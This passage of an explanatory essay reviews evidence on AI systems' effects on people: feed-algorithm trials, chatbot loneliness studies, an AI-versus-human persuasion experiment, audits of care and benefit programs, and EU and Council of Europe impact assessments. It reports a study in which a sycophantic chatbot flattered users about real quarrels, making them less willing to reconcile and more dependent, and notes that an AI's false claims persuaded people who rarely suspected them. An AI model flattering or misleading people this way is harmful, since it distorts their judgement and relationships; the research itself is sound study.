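If the council knows only that the risk is somewhere between 5 and 40 per cent, it can't tell whether dismissing all the caseworkers would be better than making no change. But keeping some of them is better than either option throughout that range, and it beats dismissing them all whenever the risk is above about 4 per cent. So the council can make a sound choice without knowing the risk more precisely.

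The spread of plausible results matters too. Without the caseworkers, the result will be either 50 or −150, and with them it will be 45 or −31. A council that couldn't survive a loss of 150 has a further reason to keep them that the averages don't capture. Likewise, the company's release has the same expected value as a certain loss of 1.001, but most people could recover from that loss and might not recover from losing 2,000.

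Reversibility has limits as a test. Switching off a chatbot doesn't bring back a patient who died after following its advice, and some irreversible changes, such as the eradication of smallpox, are worth making. The council's figures also hold only if somebody notices the failure within a year and acts on it. The Australian government could have stopped Robodebt's notices at any time but let them continue for years.

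So people also need to stay able to correct mistakes. To do that, they must find out that something is wrong, have the authority to change it, and have something to replace it with. A legislature might keep the legal right to switch off the system that collects its taxes and pays its pensions, but lose the staff who know how to do that work. Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking such losses directly, for example by measuring how many major corporate decisions AI systems make, how much money they spend without supervision, and how far democratic procedures still affect policy. They expect rules that limit AI's influence to be mostly stopgaps, since companies and countries that ignore them may gain an advantage. They also doubt that giving people more direct control would always help, because AI systems may by then have shaped the culture that voters' views depend on.

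## How effects on people are measured, and what has been found

Differences between a system's users and everyone else may come from whatever led people to use the system, rather than from the system itself. If lonely people turn to chatbots, chatbot users will be lonelier than others even if chatbots have no effect on loneliness. Researchers avoid this problem by randomly assigning people to different conditions. In a large trial, this makes the groups similar on average in everything except the condition, so the control group's results show roughly how the others would have fared under the control condition. Trials of the same kind of product can disagree because they use different control conditions as their baselines.

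### Social media feeds

A feed algorithm chooses which posts each user sees and in what order. Around the 2020 American election, Andrew Guess and other academics worked with Meta to replace the algorithm with a chronological feed for some users for three months, in samples of about 23,000 people on Facebook and 21,000 on Instagram. Those users spent less time on the platforms and saw more political posts and more posts from untrustworthy sources, but the researchers found no detectable effect on their political attitudes or on polarization.

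When the results came out in 2023, many people took them as evidence that feed algorithms were politically harmless. In 2024, Chhandak Bagchi and colleagues pointed out that Meta had introduced emergency measures around the election that reduced misinformation in its ordinary feed. So the control group's feed was unusual, and the results might not apply at other times. Others worried that the academics had depended on the company they were studying.

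Later researchers worked without the platforms' help. In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) compared the posts that Twitter's algorithm chose for its users with those a chronological feed would have shown them. The algorithm favoured posts that people were likely to click on, share or answer, and it amplified angry posts and attacks on political opponents. About 62 per cent of the political posts it chose expressed anger, compared with 52 per cent in the chronological feed. Users said these posts made them feel worse about the other side, and they didn't prefer the political posts the algorithm chose. When Milli and colleagues instead ranked posts by what users said they wanted, there was less hostility, but possibly more content that agreed with users' existing opinions. The audit measured what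 people saw and how they reacted, so it can't show whether their attitudes changed for long.

In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) reordered the feeds of 1,256 people on X (formerly Twitter) for ten days to test the effect on their attitudes. They used a language model to find posts that expressed hostility to the other party or contempt for democracy, and moved those posts up for some people and down for others. People who saw fewer of these posts became about 2 points warmer toward the other party on a 100-point scale, and people who saw more became about 2 points colder. The average American's feelings had changed by roughly that much in three years. Nobody knows whether the effect lasted much beyond the ten days, or whether it would have kept growing.

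The largest independent trial suggests why the Meta experiment might have found nothing. For *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (2026), Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues paid American users of X in 2023 to spend seven weeks on either the algorithmic or the chronological feed, assigned at random. Some of the 4,965 people who completed the trial had been using the algorithmic feed beforehand and others the chronological one, so the researchers could study the effects of switching the algorithm on and of switching it off. The table gives the difference, in percentage points, between people who switched and people who kept the feed they had.

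| Outcome | Switched the algorithm on | Switched it off |
|---|---|---|
| Gave priority to issues that Republicans stress | +4.7 | +0.9 |
| Called the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable | +5.5 | −1.0 |
| Did not have a positive view of Ukraine's president | +7.4 | −0.8 |
| Followed a conservative account | +3.7 | +0.2 |

All the effects in the middle column are statistically significant, and none in the last column are. Gauthier and colleagues found that the algorithm promoted conservative posts, and that people who saw them began to follow conservative activists. They kept following those activists after switching the algorithm off, so their feeds did not return to what they had been. Users who have turned an algorithm off are therefore a poor baseline for measuring the effect of first turning it on, and the Meta experiment had only that baseline.

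In PsyPost's *X's feed algorithm shifts users' political opinions to the right*, one of the researchers put the effects on political opinions at 0.08 to 0.12 standard deviations. A shift of 0.12 would move someone from the middle of the population to about the 55th percentile. The effect is small, but it took only seven weeks. The algorithm had no detectable effect on which party people identified with or how much they disliked the other one. According to the University of St.Gallen's *Algorithm on X effects political views in the USA*, such deeper identities may take much longer to change. The people who switched the algorithm on may have been unusual, because only 24 per cent of participants had been using the chronological feed before the trial.

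The trial can't show whether these changes were for the worse, and a conservative might welcome them. But it is good evidence that whoever controls the feed has power over people's opinions.

### Chatbots and loneliness

The question about the widower was whether he was better off with his chatbot. Researchers can use trials to measure whether people like him become less lonely when they use one, but not to determine what a good life is.

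Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, had 981 people use a chatbot for four weeks. The researchers, from the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI, randomly assigned each person to type or use one of two voices, and to have conversations that were personal, impersonal or about anything they liked. These assignments had no significant effect on loneliness, time spent with other people or dependence on the chatbot. People who used the chatbot more tended to end up lonelier and more dependent on it. But they chose how much to use it, so heavier use may not have been the cause, just as in comparisons between users and non-users. The trial also can't show whether having a chatbot is better than having none, since everyone in it had one.

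In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, Guingrich and Graziano (2025) randomly assigned 183 people to spend at least ten minutes a day for three weeks either talking to Replika, a chatbot sold as a companion, or playing word games. Overall, the chatbot made no significant difference to people's social health or relationships. However, a trial with about 90 people in each group will usually miss an effect as small as a tenth of a standard deviation. People who thought of Replika as more human reported that it affected their relationships more, but this is a correlation.

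A chatbot's warmth may matter as much as whether someone has a chatbot at all. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) altered a language model's internal workings to make it more or less friendly. They had 2,028 British adults talk to one of five versions every weekday for four weeks. At first, people rated the friendly versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale, but by the twentieth conversation the difference was 4 points. People with the friendly versions were also about 6 points sadder when conversations ended, and this gap grew over the month. Kirk and colleagues describe this as liking the chatbot less while wanting it more. The effect resembles that of Parfit's drug, but is milder. They found no discernible benefit to anyone's psychological or social health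 after four weeks.

These results are a reason not to choose a design by asking people to rate a single conversation. A developer who did so would favor the friendly version and overestimate how much people will like it a month later.

*AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, November 2026) tested the effect of taking AI assistants away. The trial recruited 625 Americans who used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day. Software blocked more than thirty AI assistants, for two weeks in one group and one day in the other. Compared with the one-day group, the two-week group became less lonely by 0.10 standard deviations, saw more people in person and felt better supported. Their mood and wider well-being did not improve, and there was no detectable difference in how much time they spent working.

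Most of these people used ChatGPT for practical tasks, not for company. So a chatbot may make people lonelier just by being useful, because someone who can ask it how to fix a spreadsheet doesn't need to ask a colleague. When Zhao and colleagues asked people in the two-week group to describe how their social lives had changed, about 8 per cent of the answers mentioned turning to other people for things they would otherwise have asked AI.

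The evidence for this effect is not yet strong. The result for loneliness was only narrowly statistically significant. Participants knew whether they had given up AI for two weeks, and people who expect a break from technology to do them good may report that it did. The researchers also accepted only people who would give up AI for $40 a week, which probably excluded those who depend on it most. Two weeks after the trial, the difference in loneliness was somewhat larger, but only 442 people answered the follow-up survey.

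The trials are compatible with one another. The review *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) reports that talking to a companion chatbot temporarily relieves loneliness. In one study, it helped about as much as talking to a human stranger, but in another, daily texting with a chatbot helped less than daily texting with a randomly chosen person. A chatbot could comfort someone for an evening and still leave him with fewer friends after a year. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) looked for this kind of long-term effect by surveying users of Character.AI, another companion service, about a year apart. It links continued companionship with lower well-being, partly through less contact with people. But only 439 of the original 1,182 users answered the second survey, and nobody assigned them to keep using the service or to stop.

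### Persuasion

The search experiment on performative power measured clicks. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) tested whether chatbots can also change what people believe, and compared them with human persuaders. Participants in Britain rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, discussed it in writing for about 14 minutes with a person or a chatbot, without being told which, and then rated their agreement again. A control group talked with a chatbot about something other than politics.

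The best human persuaders could win £1,000. The debaters, who included four world champions, chose the issues and got about eight hours of paid preparation. Some then had another eight hours of coaching, in which they could practise against the AI and see what it would have written in their place.

| Persuader | Change in agreement, compared with control | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|
| Members of the public | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
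| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Winners of a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Champion debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| The debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The AI seems to have won because it could write so much so quickly. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived almost at once, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54 words. When the researchers made the AI write at the debaters' length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. Across all conditions, the number of factual claims in a conversation predicted how much people changed their minds, whether or not the claims were true. People who read more false claims were hardly more likely to suspect that their partner had made things up.

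In the last experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with the control group, canvassers from a company that used to raise money for the charity increased the average gift by about 7 pence, and the AI increased it by about 21 pence.

But most of the effect on opinions had worn off when Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again in September 2026, typically ten months after the conversation. Among those who answered, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero. The AI also had no detectable effect on a new donation after four and a half months.

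These experiments are strong evidence that AI can out-argue skilled strangers in writing, but they tell us little about elections. The researchers told the AI to persuade and paid people to listen. Neither is true when a voter asks a chatbot about housing, though she may come back every week, and nobody knows whether the effects of repeated conversations add up. The effects of two campaigns with equally good AI might also cancel out. Hackenburg and colleagues note that AI should be compared with the persuasion it replaces, much of which is already selective or misleading.

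### Decisions about who gets care or money

When a program allocates something, an auditor can often compare its decisions with records of what people needed. In the best-known example, published in 2019, Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues studied a program that American hospitals used to pick patients for extra care. The hospital they studied automatically considered patients for this care if their risk scores were in the top 3 per cent.

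The program did not use race. It predicted the cost of each patient's care, on the assumption that sicker patients cost more. But hospitals and insurers spent about $1,800 a year less on Black patients than on equally sick white patients, partly because Black patients had less access to care. So a Black patient had to be sicker to get the same score. Near the cut-off, Black patients averaged 4.8 chronic conditions and white patients 3.8. Obermeyer and colleagues calculated that choosing patients by their health would have raised the share of Black patients in the top group from 18 to 47 per cent.

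The program predicted cost fairly accurately for both races, so testing its accuracy alone would not have revealed the problem. The mistake was to treat cost as a measure of need. When the researchers and the manufacturer changed the program to predict a combination of health and cost, the excess illness among Black patients, compared with white patients who had the same score, fell by 84 per cent.

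Governments have since audited some of their own systems, though not always in public. Britain's Department for Work and Pensions uses a program to decide which applications for advance benefit payments to check for fraud. In February 2024 its staff tested the program and found statistically significant disparities by age, disability, marital status and nationality. The findings became public that December, after the Public Law Project, a legal charity, obtained the analysis through a freedom of information request.

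Audits like these can show that a program treats similar people differently, but not what happens to them afterwards. Obermeyer and colleagues did not follow the patients who missed out, so they could not say how many became sicker because of it.

### What the trials leave out

Nearly all these studies measure what happens to the people who use a system, but other people can be affected too. In a live experiment in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), people talked to a chatbot about a real quarrel they'd had with someone. Those whose chatbot flattered them became surer they were right, less willing to make up with the other person, and keener to use the chatbot again. If they acted on this, someone who never used the chatbot could lose a friend. The two-week ChatGPT trial also didn't study the colleagues whom participants asked for help, so it can't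 show whether those colleagues enjoyed the company or resented the interruptions.

In a trial, a loss to non-users can look like a benefit to users. Suppose an employment service gives its job-hunting assistant to 100 people, and 60 of them find work, compared with 50 out of 100 in the control group. The assistant seems to have created ten jobs, but if there were only 110 jobs to fill, 55 people in each group would have found work without it, so it created no jobs and moved five from the control group to the users.

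Economists can detect when a programme helps some people at the expense of others. In a French trial of ordinary job counselling, published in 2013, Bruno Crépon and colleagues varied the share of eligible jobseekers who got the counselling in 235 areas, from none to all. They compared jobseekers without counselling across these areas and found that some of the gains from counselling had come at those people's expense. Researchers could study an AI assistant in the same way, by varying the share of people who get it from town to town. This would be harder with a feed or a chatbot that people everywhere already use.

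Effects on a whole society are harder still to measure, because both groups in a trial live in it. If politicians have learnt to write angrier posts because an algorithmic feed rewards such posts, people on a chronological feed will see them too. The trial would then show little difference between the two feeds even if the algorithm had made politics much nastier. Researchers could compare countries or periods instead, but these differ in many other ways.

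The other problem is that, apart from the Meta experiment, the trials of feeds and chatbots lasted seven weeks at most. A ten-year trial would be long enough to avoid this, but few people would keep to their assigned group, and the company would replace the system many times before it ended. Repeated surveys can detect slow changes, but they can't easily separate the system's effect from other causes. So when a four-week trial finds no harm, that is fairly good evidence against a large, quick harm to users, but hardly any evidence about the gradual loss of influence that worries Kulveit and colleagues.

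### Assessing a system before anyone uses it

Article 27 of the EU's AI Act requires some organizations to carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment before they first use a high-risk AI system. It applies to public bodies, to private companies that provide public services, and to companies that use AI to judge people's creditworthiness or to price life and health insurance. The organization must write down:

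- how it will use the system, for how long and how often
- which groups of people the system is likely to affect
- what harm it could do to them
- how people will oversee it
- what the organization will do if the harm occurs, including how people can complain

It must then notify the authority that supervises the market.

If the bank with the loan-scoring model were in the EU, it would have to do this assessment. When listing the groups the model might affect, its staff might think of people who are paid in cash. If they didn't, they could complete the assessment without helping the town. Article 27 generally doesn't apply to the social media feeds and everyday chatbots in the trials above.

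The duty was due to start in August 2026. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), amendments known as the Digital Omnibus have delayed the rules for this class of high-risk system until 2 December 2027. Public authorities may have longer for some systems. Kennedys' *The 2025 European Commission EU digital omnibus package*, which covers the original proposal, gives their deadline as 2 August 2030.

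EDRi's *AI Omnibus analysis* (2026) reports that the assessments were kept despite pressure to weaken or remove them. But organizations may now refer to the data protection assessments they already write, and EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, worries that this could become a shortcut. The bank's data protection assessment might describe in detail how the bank stores applicants' records but leave out who will be unable to get a loan. Much may depend on the official template, which the European Commission said in its November 2025 proposal it was preparing as part of its guidelines.

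The Council of Europe, a separate organization with 46 member countries, adopted a method called HUDERIA in November 2024. This voluntary method covers risks to human rights, democracy and the rule of law. Its users first study the context and ask whether AI is a suitable solution. They consult people whom the system might affect, then judge each possible harm by how serious it would be, how many people it would reach, how likely it is and whether it is reversible. They then plan how to prevent or reduce the harms, and repeat the process as the system and its surroundings change. HUDERIA therefore covers people who don't use the system and effects on institutions, both of which the trials mostly miss. But it relies on judgement where the trials have measurements, and a team that has already bought a system may underestimate the risks.

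### Whether assessments change decisions

Nobody has had to comply with Article 27 yet, so there is no record of its effects. It also appears that nobody has compared organizations that carry out the kind of assessment it requires with similar ones that don't. The available evidence consists mostly of single cases and experience with related laws.

Since July 2023, New York City employers who use certain automated hiring tools have had to publish an independent bias audit. Lucas Wright and colleagues checked 391 employers and found audits from 18. They could not tell how many of the others were breaking the law, because employers largely decide for themselves whether their tools are covered. A company with a bad result could also avoid publishing it by deciding that the law didn't apply.

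Britain's benefits department tested its program and kept using it after finding the disparities, arguing that a member of staff always makes the final decision. This safeguard is relevant, but the program still influences whom the staff investigate.

A better example is Amsterdam, which wanted a program to pick out welfare applications that deserved investigation and hoped it would be fairer than the city's caseworkers. City staff tested an early version, found that it wrongly flagged too many people who weren't Dutch, and adjusted the training data to correct this. They also consulted a council that represents welfare recipients. The council opposed the whole idea, but the city went ahead with a trial on real applications in 2023. This time the program wrongly flagged too many Dutch people and too many women, and it did no better than the caseworkers at finding applications that needed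 investigation. The city abandoned the program that November because of these results.
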